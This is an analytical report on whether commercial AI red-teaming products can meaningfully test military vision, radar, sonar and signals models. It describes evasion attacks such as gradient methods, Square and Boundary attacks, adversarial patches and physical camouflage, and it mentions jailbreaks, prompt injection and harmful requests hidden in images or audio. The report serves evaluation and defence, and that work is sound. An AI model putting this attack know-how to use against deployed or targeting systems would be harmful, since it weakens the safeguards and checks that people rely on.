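# Do Commercial AI Attack-Simulation Tools Fit Military Vision, Radar, Sonar and Signals Models?

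## Attack-simulation products, military sensor models, and what counts as coverage

An attack-simulation product is commercial software that automatically sends hostile inputs to an AI system and reports which ones succeed. Vendors also call this automated red teaming. Most of these products were originally designed for chatbots and classifiers (models that give one label to a whole input) that customers reach over a web interface. Armed forces also use sensor models, which are machine-learning models that take measurements of the physical world as input, such as images, radar echoes, sonar returns or radio signals. Their output helps people identify what is present and sometimes decide what to strike.

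Some companies that make attack-simulation software also sell to defense ministries, so it matters whether the software suits sensor models. The software produces a score at the end of every run. Whether that score is meaningful for a drone's camera model depends on what inputs the software can send, how it evaluates the result, and how much lies between the model and the battlefield.

### What an attack-simulation product does

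A run has four steps, which are similar across vendors. Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, lists its product's steps as creating a target, submitting a scan, running the attacks and retrieving a report.

The target is an endpoint, a network address that accepts an input and returns the model's output. The user enters the address, the login credentials and the message format. Palo Alto Networks' *Targets* also describes channels to private endpoints and adapters for unusual protocols. Once connected, the software can submit inputs and receive labels or confidence values, which NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls query access in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. A black-box attacker has only this access, while a white-box attacker also knows the model's internal weights.

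Then the software sends attack inputs. Against a chatbot, these are prompts that the software rewrites in a cipher, in another language or inside a role-play. Against an image classifier, they are altered copies of a picture that the model classified correctly. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) treat both as one loop: propose a candidate, try it on the target, score the result, refine and try again. The three work for a vendor, Dreadnode, and their loop is a fair description of much of this software.

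Chatbot outputs are harder to judge than classifier outputs. A tester can check whether a classifier's label changed, but someone has to decide whether a chatbot's text is harmful, and vendors often use a second language model for this. Microsoft warns in its *AI Red Teaming Agent* documentation that this can produce false positives, and it advises users to review the results.

The last step turns the verdicts into a score, usually the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that succeeded. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Red Teaming using Attack Library Report* adds a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the number and severity of the successful attacks. The software repeats each prompt several times because chatbots' answers vary, but it counts an attack that succeeds more than once as a single success. This rule makes sense for a chatbot, where leaking a password once is already a failure,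 but it fits less well with a camera that delivers thirty frames a second.

### What military sensor models do

Drone video is the best-known case. According to *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), a report from the American policy institute SCSP, the Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 because drones were producing video faster than analysts could process it. Maven's core function was object detection. Unlike a classifier, a detector also locates each object. Given a frame of a road, it returns a box around each vehicle it finds, with a label and a confidence for each box. According to *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, a page from NGA, the US agency for imagery and mapping, Maven's detections feed into several other military platforms. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that the targeting platform named in the title grew from about 50,000 users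 in January 2026 to over 100,000 by September. The Pentagon's chief AI officer credited the platform with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines echoes gathered along a flight path into an image, and it works at night and through cloud. A typical SAR model takes a small cut-out around a suspected vehicle and names its type, such as a tank or a missile launcher. The image resembles a grainy photograph, but its brightness shows how strongly each surface reflected the radar's pulses, and turning the vehicle a few degrees can change the pattern considerably.

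Passive sonar uses underwater microphones to pick up the hum of engines and the beat of propellers. Software turns the sound into a spectrogram, a chart with time along one axis, frequency along the other and loudness shown as brightness. A model then labels the chart as a tanker, a fishing boat or a submarine.

A receiver converts an intercepted radio wave into a stream of paired numbers that record its strength and phase. A model can classify the type of transmission, or the type of radar that sent it, from a short stretch of this stream without first converting it to an image.

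### From the scene to a decision

In all four cases the model sits in the middle of a chain. The chain starts with a scene, such as a truck under trees or a ship at sea. Light, sound or radio waves travel from the scene to a sensor, which records them with some blur, noise and limits of resolution. Signal processing then turns the recording into input for the model. A camera system compresses and resizes the image, a SAR system forms an image from the echoes, and a sonar system combines many microphones to listen in one direction, then computes the spectrogram. The model labels the result. A tracker links detections over time into the path of a single object, and normally waits for several detections before it reports a path. At the end a person decides what to do, usually with other information as well.

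An enemy in the field works at the start of this chain, using a physical attack, which changes the object or scene that the sensor observes. The enemy can paint the truck, hang a net over it, park a decoy beside it or switch on a transmitter, but the effect has to survive the sensor and the signal processing to reach the model. Most attack-simulation products use a digital attack, which edits the data after the sensor has recorded it, and send the finished file to the model's endpoint. The test therefore skips the scene, the sensor and the signal processing. It usually stops at the model's output too, so the score doesn't cover the tracker or the person.

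That shortcut is deliberate. A chatbot's attacker types the prompt, so the attack does enter at the model's input. Even so, OWASP's *AI security testing*, a guide from a nonprofit security foundation, advises chatbot testers to send their prompts through the whole system, including its filters, rather than straight to the model. The equivalent for a sensor model would be to place the disturbance in front of the lens, or at least add it to the raw recording.

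### Evasion, formally

An evasion attack is a change to a model's input, made when the model is in use, that causes a wrong output. Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for an input and $y$ for the correct output. Let $S$ be the set of changes that the rules of the test allow. The attack succeeds if it finds

$$d \in S \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x+d) \neq y.$$

If the attacker wants one particular wrong answer $t$, the condition becomes $f(x+d) = t$, and the attack is a targeted one.

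Trying changes at random is slow, so attackers turn the search into an optimization. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the form that most later work uses. They take the loss $L$, a number that grows as the model's output gets worse, and look for the allowed change that makes it largest:

$$\max_{d \in S} \; L(f(x+d),\, y).$$

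A white-box attacker can compute, for every pixel, whether making it brighter or darker raises the loss. The fast gradient sign method takes one step, moving every pixel by a fixed amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and, whenever a step leaves $S$, moves the result back to the nearest allowed point. A black-box attacker has to estimate these directions by querying the model repeatedly, but NIST notes that recent methods can fool classifiers with typically fewer than 1,000 queries.

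Finding such a $d$ proves that the model has a weakness within $S$. Failing to find one is some evidence that the model has no such weakness, but not proof. When Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points around the same image, the runs ended at very similar losses, which suggests that a gradient search rarely misses a much more damaging change nearby. They also point out that a model with a small loss for every change in $S$ is guaranteed to resist every attack within $S$, though not attacks outside it.

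$S$ is usually a perturbation budget, a limit on how far the input may be changed. A common budget caps the largest change to any pixel, for instance at 8 steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale; others cap the number of changed pixels or the total size of the change. Mądry and colleagues chose the per-pixel cap as a stand-in for "looks the same to a person", and called for fuller notions of similarity in later work. Small pixel changes keep the mathematics simple and the results comparable, but they are an odd model of an enemy, because only someone who had already broken into the computer could shift each pixel by 8 steps.

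An adversarial patch is a pattern, printed or painted on or near an object, that is computed to make a model miss or mislabel the object. Testing against patches needs a different set $S$, which allows very large changes inside a small region, only in colors a printer can produce, and no changes elsewhere. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers about 0.6 percent of a 640 by 640 frame, but each pixel under it may change by up to 255 steps, about 32 times the cap above. A model could pass the small-change test perfectly and still have no protection against the patch, because that test's set doesn't include it.

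An enemy trying to fool a radar model is limited to echoes that can be physically produced. They can bolt metal reflectors to a vehicle or cover it with absorbing material, but the radar's processing determines how the resulting echoes appear in the SAR image, so they cannot directly brighten one chosen pixel.

It helps to write the sensing chain into the formula. Let $s$ be the scene, $g$ everything that the sensor and the signal processing do to it, and $U$ the set of things an enemy could do to the scene. The model's input is $x = g(s)$. If the enemy makes the change $u$ (and writing $s+u$ for the altered scene is only shorthand), then the change that arrives at the model is

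$$d = g(s+u) - g(s), \qquad u \in U.$$

The set that matters in the field contains every $d$ that some $u$ in $U$ can produce. It only partly overlaps with the small pixel changes allowed by a budget, because many of those changes correspond to nothing anyone could build, and many things people can build cause changes far over budget. A pixel test can therefore be both too harsh and too lenient on the same model. A physical attacker also needs a $u$ that works on average over many versions of $g$, since $g$ changes as the drone moves and the light shifts. NIST calls the standard technique for this "expectation over transformation."

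*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) made a similar complaint, that papers on defenses had mostly studied "abstract, toy games that do not relate to any specific security concern". It sorts attackers by what they are free to submit. Under the strictest rules, the attacker receives an input and may alter it only in ways no human could notice. Looser rules allow visible changes that preserve the content, any input that looks unsuspicious, or any input that still does its job. Under the loosest rules, the attacker may submit anything. Most military deception falls under the looser rules. A camouflaged launcher must still drive and fire, but the size of the change doesn't matter because the other side has no picture of the same launcher without its net for comparison. A decoy must look unsuspicious, while a jammer faces very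 few restrictions. *SoK* (2024), a later survey of attacker knowledge, also starts by translating practical restrictions on the attacker into mathematical constraints on the input. If the tester gets the restrictions wrong, the calculation may be correct but will address a different problem.

Evidence from real attacks supports the same conclusion. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages, in which researchers reviewed 4,600 images that the system had marked as uncertain and identified 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had cropped, masked and blurred the images without using any optimization.

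### Four conditions of coverage

In AI attack simulation, "coverage" often means the number of attacks available. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) recommends automation because testers struggle to cover the many possible attacks by hand. Dheekonda and colleagues count more than 45 attack strategies and more than 450 ways of transforming a prompt. Such counts are a fair measure of coverage when all the attacks apply to the target, but ways of rewording a sentence add no coverage for a model that processes radar echoes.

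For sensor models it is more useful to define coverage as the extent to which a tool meets four conditions:

1. *Reach*: the tool can give the model inputs in the form the model takes, and can read its full output.
2. *Realism*: the attacks are ones that a real adversary could carry out.
3. *Scoring*: the score tracks the harm that matters to the user.
4. *Prediction*: the results predict how the model behaves in the field.

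Reach is the easiest to check, since a customer can often do so from the documentation. A private network needn't be a barrier, as the adapters mentioned above show. Data formats are a bigger barrier, because a model that takes a stream of paired radio samples can't process a text prompt or a JPEG. A model on an aircraft may also have no endpoint.

Realism depends on the adversary, so no vendor can certify it once for every customer. OWASP asks testers to decide, before they search for attacks, whether an attacker could reasonably create the inputs, given how the system collects its data and the lighting, noise, interference and timing. In its example, a low-resolution camera feeds the system directly, so an attacker has little chance of making small, precise changes to what the camera records. If the answer is uncertain, OWASP asks for a separate feasibility test.

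Scoring goes wrong in ways that are easy to miss, because the score looks so definite. Suppose an attack makes a detector miss a vehicle in 70 percent of video frames, and a product reports a success rate of 70 percent. Suppose also that the tracker opens a track once it gets three detections within five frames. If the misses fall independently, the chance of that in any given five frames is about 16 percent, and over the six such groups in one second of video it is about 66 percent. The vehicle would probably lose its cover within a second. But the misses may well not be independent. The same patch at the same angle in the same light tends to give the same result from frame to frame, and then the vehicle could stay hidden for a whole pass. A rate of 70 percent is compatible with either outcome. (The numbers are invented for illustration; real trackers vary.)

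The kind of error matters as much as the rate. A missed launcher, a false alarm in an empty field and a bus labeled as a launcher each count as one success for the attacker, but they lead to very different harm. At some 340 targets a day, it would be unwise to assume that a person checks every detection before anyone acts on it, unless we know how many people do the checking and what they have to look at.

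OWASP gives an invented example in which the verdict depends on whether an attacker could realistically create the inputs and how much harm the errors would cause, not on the number of wrong labels. A model estimates a horse's age from a photograph. The tester first queries it as an outsider would and finds some images that fool it, but an attacker couldn't realistically create most of them, and the rest cause harmless errors, so the system has not yet failed. The tester then trains a copy of the model on a public set of horse pictures, attacks the copy, and tries the resulting images on the original. Some of them work, and one would cause unacceptable harm, so the system fails.

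Prediction is the most demanding condition, and only evidence from outside the tool can meet it. It depends on whether an attack made against one model, or in simulation, still works on another model or in the field (transfer). The whole profession is short of data on this, and the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown", according to DARPA's *SABER* program page.

One could object that if hardly anybody can show that test results predict field behavior, every tool, good or bad, will fail a definition that requires it. This objection has some merit, and the condition can be read less strictly. A tool is useful even if it can't predict that a patch will work 40 percent of the time over a desert, as long as the model that does better in the test also does better outdoors. A buyer choosing between two models needs no more than that. But even this weaker claim needs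 some outdoor results to support it.

White-box tests are meant to measure a system against the worst case, as NIST explains, but that worst case covers only attacks inside $S$. If $S$ contains only small pixel changes, surviving the test doesn't show that a model would withstand a net, a patch or a reflector.

### Two hard cases

A tool that accepts any image but scores only whole-image labels can misreport attacks on an object detector. The software of Dheekonda and colleagues is close to such a tool in its standard form, since it judges attacks on conventional models by perturbation size and classification accuracy. If a drone frame contains five vehicles, the detector returns five boxes, but the tool accepts only one label. An engineer could write a small adapter that reports "vehicle" whenever there is at least one box. An attack that hides four of the five vehicles would then leave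 the label unchanged, and the report would record a failed attack on a robust model. If the adapter instead passes on the label of the most confident box, a trivial change from "truck" to "van" counts as a success even though all five boxes stay in place.

In the drone case, the tool only partly meets the reach criterion, because it can send the model an image but doesn't get most of the output back. It fails on scoring. These results apply only to this pairing of tool and model. A SAR model that identifies the vehicle in a cropped image returns one label for the whole image, so the same scoring would suit it fairly well. The problem there would be realism, because the tool would change pixels in ways that no radar echo could. Dreadnode's software lets users write their own connections and scoring rules, so a competent team could make it count missed vehicles in the drone case. The team would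 then have supplied the missing coverage itself, and a buyer should consider the cost of that work along with the price of the license.

Submitting a sonar spectrogram as if it were a photograph seems to work better at first, because the file is an image, the model returns one label, and the tool accepts both. Official terminology also encourages this step, since NIST counts SAR, infrared and laser scans as image data. NIST notes that gradient methods apply directly to images because their values are continuous, and the values in a spectrogram are continuous too. The optimization will run, and it will probably find a change to the spectrogram that alters the label.

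An image-attack tool produces an altered spectrogram, but there may be no sound that matches it. Spectrograms are computed from overlapping slices of a recording. With slices of 1,024 samples that each start 256 samples after the last, every 256 new samples yield 513 loudness values, or about two pixels per sample. The pixel values therefore depend on one another, and an edit that treats them as independent will almost always produce a combination that no sound could. Loudness values also don't simply add. When a new tone meets an existing one of the same frequency, the two may reinforce or cancel each other depending on their phase, which the spectrogram doesn't record. An attacker can easily brighten a patch of the spectrogram by making noise in the water, but darkening one requires quieting the ship or canceling its sound at the microphones, which is much harder. NIST reports a similar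 problem in computer security, where two research groups found that attack methods borrowed from continuous data such as images produced examples that could not exist as real network traffic.

So the test appears to satisfy reach and scoring but fails on realism. The remedy is to alter the recorded sound, limit $S$ to noises that a plausible source could make at a plausible distance, and run the navy's own signal processing on the altered recording before the model gets its input. A trial at sea would still be needed to show whether the results hold up there.

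Treating the sonar chart as a photograph is accurate for one adversary, an intruder on the ship's network who can edit the file after processing and before it reaches the model. That intruder can produce any chart, so the pixel test is realistic. But Gilmer and colleagues caution that if an attacker can get what they want more easily without causing a labeling error, a test built on labeling errors may miss what matters about the system's security. An intruder who can rewrite the sonar chart can probably also delete the contact from the operator's screen.

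## What commercial products document that they test

A buyer can check which kinds of models a product can test without running it, as long as the vendor has published what the software sends to a model and what it reads back. Marketing pages seldom include these details. They name the kinds of AI the company hopes to protect, sometimes in terms as broad as "predictive AI". The industry uses that term for models that classify or forecast rather than write, which includes both credit scoring and missile-warning radar. Technical documentation is better evidence because engineers who follow it soon find any errors. Marketing and documentation often conflict on whether a product supports sensor models, sometimes on the same vendor's website.

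### Mindgard's image test

Mindgard, a British company that grew out of research at Lancaster University, is a good worked example because it published enough about one image test for an outsider to reconstruct it. Its *AI Red Teaming for Image Models* (January 2025) announced that the company's software could now attack any image classifier, wherever the customer hosted it.

The customer starts with a short configuration file, which holds the model's address, an access key, the name of a set of pictures and a numbered list of the labels the model can give. Mindgard explains in the tool's instructions that it needs the list because many classifiers don't return a probability for every class. The software then posts a picture to the address as a JPEG file, and the model has to reply within 60 seconds with some labels and a score for each. (In the sample request the file's name is cats.jpg,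 and the sample reply puts "stretcher" first with a score of 0.44. That is presumably a slip in the instructions rather than a successful attack.)

This format suits a classifier but not a detector, because it has no field for the position of a bounding box. A SAR model might accept a JPEG if someone first converted the radar image to an ordinary grayscale picture.

The customer picks one of six fixed image sets rather than supplying images: brain scans, chest X-rays, scanned documents, satellite images, handwritten digits or bean leaves. The satellite set, EuroSAT, comes closest to military work. Its ten classes are all kinds of land cover: annual crops, permant crops, pasture, forest, herbaceous vegetation, highways, industrial areas, residential areas, rivers, and seas or lakes. None is a vehicle, a ship or an aircraft. An evasion attack needs an image that the model already labels correctly.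 A model that tells tanks from trucks has no correct label for a pasture, so there would be nothing to attack, and any score the software produced would be meaningless. The test would be much more useful to an agency that maps crops and forests from space.

Mindgard's free tier offered two attacks, both black-box. The first, Square Attack, lays small random squares of noise on the picture and searches for positions and sizes that push the model toward a wrong answer. Mindgard gives the example of a cat that still looks like a cat to a person while the model starts to see a dog. The second, Boundary Attack, works backward. As Mindgard describes it, the search starts from an image that the model already gets wrong, such as random noise, and changes it little by little to resemble the real picture, while making sure that the label stays wrong. In the notation used earlier, it has no fixed set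 $S$ of allowed changes. It looks for the smallest change that works:

$$\min_{d} \; \lVert d \rVert \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x+d) \neq y,$$

where $\lVert d \rVert$ is the size of the change.

A success rate is hard to interpret without the size of the changes made to the input. Boundary Attack starts with an input the model already mislabels and keeps it mislabeled while shrinking the change, so it succeeds almost by design, and the only informative result is how small the change is at the end. Mindgard's demonstration on a handwritten-digit classifier gave a risk score of 80 percent for Square Attack and 100 percent for Boundary Attack, but the announcement doesn't report the size of the changes. Mindgard may well apply a size limit before it counts a success, but without knowing the limit, a reader can't tell whether a 7 became a 1 after an invisible change or after noise had covered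 most of the digit.

Square Attack sends the model more than 300 altered pictures, which takes about five minutes if the model answers once a second. Boundary Attack sends more than 3,000, which takes about 50 minutes. An attacker could do this to a model that a company exposes on the internet. An enemy looking up at a drone can't submit 3,000 trial pictures and see the model's answers, unless they have captured or copied the model and can run it themselves.

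Some of these limits apply only to the free tier. Mindgard writes in the same announcement that its paid product, Mindgard Enterprise, offers a wider selection of data, attacks and mitigation techniques, and of image models "beyond classifiers". Those models might include detectors, but Mindgard doesn't name the additional models or attacks in the announcement, so a defense buyer would have to ask.

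Mindgard's documentation explains image evasion with a threat scenario that goes far beyond what the test does. In the scenario, a military contractor has released a system that recognizes drones from camera images or lidar (laser ranging) data. A hostile state obtains the underlying model, perhaps by stealing it. It computes the smallest changes that fool the model, prints them as stickers that look like innocent patterns, and puts them on its drones. Mindgard writes that the perturbations computed offline "transfer to the real world", and the system fails to recognize the drones.

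Little in this story matches the documented test. The attacker in the story works from a stolen copy of the model, while the free attacks treat the model as a black box. Neither Square Attack nor Boundary Attack, as Mindgard describes them, includes a step that would make a pattern printable or keep it working as the drone turns. Both attacks produce an altered JPEG, and a lidar scan isn't a JPEG. Only outdoor measurements can show whether a pattern computed on a stored image still works on a flying object, so Mindgard's unqualified claim that it does is the weakest part of the scenario.

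Mindgard's documentation has since changed. As of mid-2026, its *CLI Reference* describes a command-line tool for testing large language models and the applications that use them. Every test request must contain a slot for a text prompt, and there is no option for images. A customer's own dataset is a text file of 3 to 1,000 prompts, one per line. Before a test, the tool sends a greeting and checks that the model answers. The reference's explanation of the risk threshold is confusing, because it defines the threshold as the percentage of tests that must pass but then counts a result above it as a failure.

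Mindgard's *Offensive Security Testing for AI Systems*, a marketing page, still offers tests of "image, audio and multi-modal models", and Lancaster University's *Mindgard Ltd* describes the platform as not tied to any one type of neural network. Mindgard's *AI Attack Library* mainly discusses agents (language models that can use tools and act on their own) and reconnaissance before an attack. The image test may remain in the enterprise product or the web interface, or "image" may now mean a chatbot that accepts pictures. Both readings fit what Mindgard has published, and a customer with a drone camera would need to know which is right.

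### Dreadnode and the smallest change

Dreadnode's current documentation covers attacks on image classifiers more completely than that of any other enterprise vendor discussed here. *Evasion* describes five methods for images. HopSkipJump and Boundary Attack need only the model's output label, so they work even when the owner hides the confidence values. SimBA changes one value at a time and measures the effect on the model's confidence. Square Attack, which Dreadnode recommends for images, searches at random while limiting how much each pixel can change. ZOO uses repeated queries to estimate which direction of change would hurt the model most, and it needs a great many queries for large inputs.

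The choice of attack method can change the test result. Some defenses leave a model as fragile as before but make its gradients useless to an attacker, which is known as gradient masking. A tool that relied on gradients would then wrongly report that the model is robust. Dreadnode points out that the label-only attacks don't use gradients, so masking doesn't affect them.

Its report is also more useful than a percentage because it gives the size of the change, the number of pixels changed, the number of queries and a curve showing how the change shrinks as the attacker makes more queries. A reader can see that one model failed under a faint change after 50 queries and another under a large change after 500, although both attacks succeeded.

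The size of a change can still mislead, because it is usually measured by squaring the change in each pixel, adding the squares and taking the square root. In a 28-by-28-pixel picture of a digit, with brightness running from 0 to 1, a size of 3 could mean that nine pixels went from black to white or that all 784 pixels shifted by about 0.11. The nine pixels resemble a tiny sticker, whereas the even shift resembles a haze over the whole picture that nobody could apply to a real object. The number of changed pixels distinguishes the two afterward, but the search doesn't specifically target sticker-like changes.

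Dreadnode's rule for reading the result is a more serious problem for a military user. Under this rule, a model is exposed if a tiny change and a few queries flip the label. It has held if the attacker needs so many queries that rate limits would stop them, or a change so large that the picture looks corrupted. The rule makes sense for a forged document that a clerk will glance at, but no one is checking a drone's camera images in the same way, so a model could hold by this rule and still miss every truck that carries a conspicuous patch.

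Dreadnode, like Mindgard, introduces the subject with a physical attack, in which stickers make a car mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. Its worked example is again a classifier of handwritten digits, with a cap of 500 queries. Dreadnode's *Traditional ML Red Teaming* says the tests work against any endpoint that takes an input and returns a label or a list of probabilities. A detector returns boxes, so the customer would have to write an adapter to test one. The endpoint must also provide three helper addresses for sample data, as Dreadnode's demonstration models do. A fielded sensor model won't have these, but a competent engineer could add them to a laboratory copy.

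### HiddenLayer's claims and its defense awards

HiddenLayer, a company in Austin, Texas, makes broader claims than Mindgard and documents less publicly. HiddenLayer (2025) promises security for "Agentic, Generative, and Predictive AI Applications", and a radar classifier would count as predictive AI. *Simulate Attacks on Your AI*, the company's page for its attack-simulation product, covers prompts, jailbreaks (prompts that get a chatbot to break its rules) and attacks on tokens (the pieces a language model splits text into). It lists capabilities such as strengthening a chatbot's standing instructions and forcing an agent to attempt harmful actions, but doesn't mention images, radar or sound.

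These statements needn't contradict each other, because the platform has several parts. HiddenLayer can protect a predictive model by scanning its file for malicious code or monitoring its traffic, without sending it adversarial images. Protection for "predictive AI" therefore doesn't imply simulated attacks on predictive models. HiddenLayer also sells red teaming by its own specialists, who might be able to attack a sensor model by hand, but this is a consulting service that the software license doesn't include.

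The company's defense awards paid for defensive software rather than attack simulation, and they provide no evidence about sensor models. HiddenLayer (2023) announced a $1.25 million contract from AFWERX, the Air Force's innovation arm, under the federal small-business research program SBIR. The announcement mentions "specific Air Force scenarios" but names no type of model. Daigle (2023), in *AI contract with U.S. Air Force will secure smart systems*, reports that HiddenLayer was to install a scanner for model files, security audit reporting, and a detection and response tool that watches a model's activity for signs of an attack.

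In April 2024 HiddenLayer (2024) announced a further $1.8 million under STTR, a sister program that pairs a small company with a research institution, in this case the University at Buffalo. The focus was again detection and response, but the company also promised research on attack methods. In *UB faculty part of partnership to accelerate AI security*, Manne (2024) quotes Sanjukta Smith, one of the Buffalo investigators, who gives image classification and fraud detection as examples of the models at risk. Image classification is the closest any of these announcements comes to a sensor model, but Smith was describing the general problem, not a test the team had run.

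In December 2025 HiddenLayer announced its place on SHIELD, a Missile Defense Agency contract with a ceiling of $151 billion that supports the Golden Dome missile shield. Nearly all offers for the contract succeeded. ClearanceJobs' *Contracts Valued at $7.5 Million and Above* reproduces the Pentagon's notice from January 2026, which adds 340 awards to earlier rounds of 1,014 and 1,086, for a total of 2,440 awards from 2,463 offers, or about 99 percent. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Rejected Few Golden Dome Bidders in Making 2,400 Awards* (2026) counts 2,374 companies when grouped by parent company.

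The award also brought no money by itself. A place on SHIELD lets a company compete for work, and the Pentagon commits funds only when it places an order. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MDA Picks Diverse Contractor Pool to Compete for Homeland Defense Projects* reports that the first companies chosen had received nothing at that point. The $151 billion ceiling is the most that all the holders together could earn from SHIELD.

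In June 2026 HiddenLayer (2026) reported that it had become "Awardable" on Tradewinds, the Pentagon's online marketplace for AI. Tradewinds is a library of pitch videos that officials have scored, meant to speed up purchases. The scoring may be demanding, but it assesses the pitch and doesn't involve testing the software on a government model.

The Air Force has agreed to pay HiddenLayer about $3 million for monitoring and research, and the company can bid for more work. HiddenLayer offers a version of its platform that runs on networks with no outside connection, which removes one obstacle to using it on military models, many of which sit on such networks. The public record of the awards does not show whether the company has ever attacked a sensor model, though any such work may be secret.

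### CalypsoAI's move from vision to language

CalypsoAI is the best evidence that a commercial company can build tests for sensor models, and that it may later stop doing so. According to CalypsoAI (2021), veterans of the Pentagon and its research agency DARPA founded the company in 2018, after finding that officials shelved AI projects because they couldn't validate the models. *Secure AI*, inknowvation's record of federal research awards, lists $3.25 million from the Air Force to adapt the company's product, VESPR, to military needs, for August 2020 to January 2022. The plan for the preceding phase included assessing white-box and black-box systems and giving the Air Force access to an automated attack generator.

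CalypsoAI launched VESPR in June 2021 for systems "from computer vision to natural language processing", and named the Air Force and the Department of Homeland Security among its first users. GovConWire's *CalypsoAI’s Mitchell Sipus* describes a later version, VESPR Validate, in which an agency uploaded its algorithm and test data and got back a report on the algorithm's performance. This avoids the main weakness of Mindgard's free test, because the agency supplies its own pictures. It could also allow white-box attacks, because whoever holds the uploaded model can inspect its weights. However, the agency has to put its model into another company's software.

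CalypsoAI then moved toward radar. inknowvation's *Improved Accuracy and Speed for GEOINT Missions* records a $735,253 award, running from July 2022 to October 2023, for testing models that work on synthetic aperture radar (SAR) data. Intelligence Community News' *CalypsoAI starts work with NASIC* says the company would extend VESPR Validate to SAR with the National Air and Space Intelligence Center, which analyzes foreign air and space threats. This is the most specific link between any of these products and a military sensor model other than a camera's, but both sources describe planned work, and neither reports what the finished tool did. The award summary mentions ways to quantify a model's performance, which a tool can do with clean or noisy data without simulating an enemy.

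After the rapid rise of language models and agents, CalypsoAI became an early leader in securing them, according to Paladin Capital Group's *Paladin led the Series A and follow-on financings for CalypsoAI*, an investor's account. The networking company F5 agreed to buy CalypsoAI in September 2025. SiliconANGLE's *F5 acquires AI security provider CalypsoAI for $180M* (2025) reports an all-cash price of more than four times what CalypsoAI had raised. By then, its platform ran thousands of attack scenarios a month and provided guardrails against data leaks and policy violations, according to CyberScoop's *F5 to acquire AI security firm CalypsoAI for $180 million*.

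CalypsoAI doesn't seem to have said publicly why it dropped vision and radar, but the reason may have been too few customers rather than a technical flaw. Its two Air Force projects brought in about $4.1 million over four years, roughly 2 percent of the sale price. Because of this change, a buyer can learn little from a 2021 or 2022 defense award about what the successor product does today, even if the vendor's history still mentions the award.

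### Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and F5

Cisco has a similar history. It acquired Robust Intelligence, an American startup that sold a testing product called RIME. The company's *RIME and machine learning* lists image classification and object detection among the supported tasks. For both tasks, its *CV Tests* (2022) describes tests of abnormal inputs, drift from the original data distribution, subsets where the model performs poorly, and transformed images. Most of these tests seem to check for natural degradation, meaning a loss of quality that nobody designed to fool the model, rather than search for an enemy's most effective attack.

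RIME's severity score combined how much damage a type of failure does with how common the condition is in the customer's reference data. Fog that ruins every image but comes twice a year would not necessarily score higher than mild glare that comes every afternoon. This reasoning doesn't hold if an enemy can choose the day of the attack, but military users might still want the feature and not find it in newer products. RIME could also run on stored predictions, without access to the model, though Robust Intelligence recommended connecting the model.

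Robust Intelligence (2022) also announced an Air Force contract, with a ceiling of $950 million, which again gave it the right to compete with others for orders. Cisco bought the company in October 2024 and describes Robust Intelligence's work as foundational to its current product, AI Defense. In its May 2026 data sheet, Cisco counts more than 200 attack techniques and threat subcategories, including over 45 for prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a language model), over 30 for data privacy and over 50 for safety. The contents list of Cisco's *AI Defense User Guide*, dated August 2026, has topics on standard and adaptive red teaming but none on vision. Cisco no longer advertises the detector tests, though they may still be in the code.

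Palo Alto Networks does document image attacks, but they test whether a chatbot that refuses a typed request will obey the same request in a picture. According to *Scan Modalities*, an image attack is a PNG file with, for example, a harmful request written in it, which the software sends with a text prompt. Users have to switch on text before they can switch on images. With some effort, one of the custom adapters that Palo Alto Networks supports could probably deliver such a PNG to a drone's detector, but the detector would look for vehicles in the image rather than read the request.

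The software's audio attacks come closer to the physical world because they include commands hidden under noise or music, and a sonar recording could use the same WAV format. But when a model answers an audio clip in text, the software scores the answer with its chatbot judges, which check for unsafe content. If a sonar model identified a submarine as a "fishing boat", the judge would pass this serious error because the answer contains nothing unsafe.

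F5 advertises more than 10,000 new attack patterns a month for its AI Red Team product. The product page says the software attacks models, applications and agents, but the FAQ on the same page says a campaign currently targets a deployed model or application "rather than an agent specifically". F5's solution guide divides the attacks into long adaptive conversations, stored malicious prompts, and operational attacks that overload the system until it slows down or crashes. Operational attacks have an obvious counterpart for sensor models, since a missile warning that arrives a minute late can be useless. But F5 presents these attacks as stress tests for AI applications and doesn't mention sensor data. F5's training exercise *Lab 3* has students open a report in which each piece of evidence is an attack prompt, and filter the prompts by whether they worked.

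The table compares the enterprise products, including two that their makers have since replaced. "Query access" again means the software can submit inputs and read the outputs.

| Product | Input types | Attack types | Access needed | Score reported | Date of page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mindgard, image test | JPEG pictures from fixed sets | Square Attack, Boundary Attack | Query access, with labels and scores | Risk score in percent | January 2025 |
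| Mindgard, command-line tool | Text prompts | Jailbreaks, multi-step conversations | Query access | Result against a risk threshold | Undated |
| Dreadnode | Images, tables, text | Five image attacks, several for text | Query access; some attacks need only the label | Success, size of change, pixels changed, queries | Undated |
| HiddenLayer | Prompts to models and agents | Jailbreaks, token-level attacks, agent misuse | Not stated | Automated report, no named score | Undated |
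| Palo Alto Networks | Text, documents, PNG pictures, sound clips | Harmful requests and hidden instructions | Query access to a chatbot or agent | Attack success rate, risk score from 0 to 100 | Undated |
| Cisco AI Defense | Prompts to models, applications and agents | Prompt injection, privacy, security, safety | Query access | Vulnerability report | May 2026 |
| F5 AI Red Team | Text prompts | Adaptive conversations, stored prompts, overload | Query access | Two security indexes, CASI and ARS | Undated |
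| Robust Intelligence RIME (replaced) | Tables, text, images | Abnormal, shifted and transformed inputs | Model, or stored predictions | Severity score | 2022 |
| CalypsoAI VESPR (replaced) | Images, text; radar planned | Automated attacks, performance tests | Uploaded model and test data | Performance report | June 2021 |

### Companies that specialize in vision

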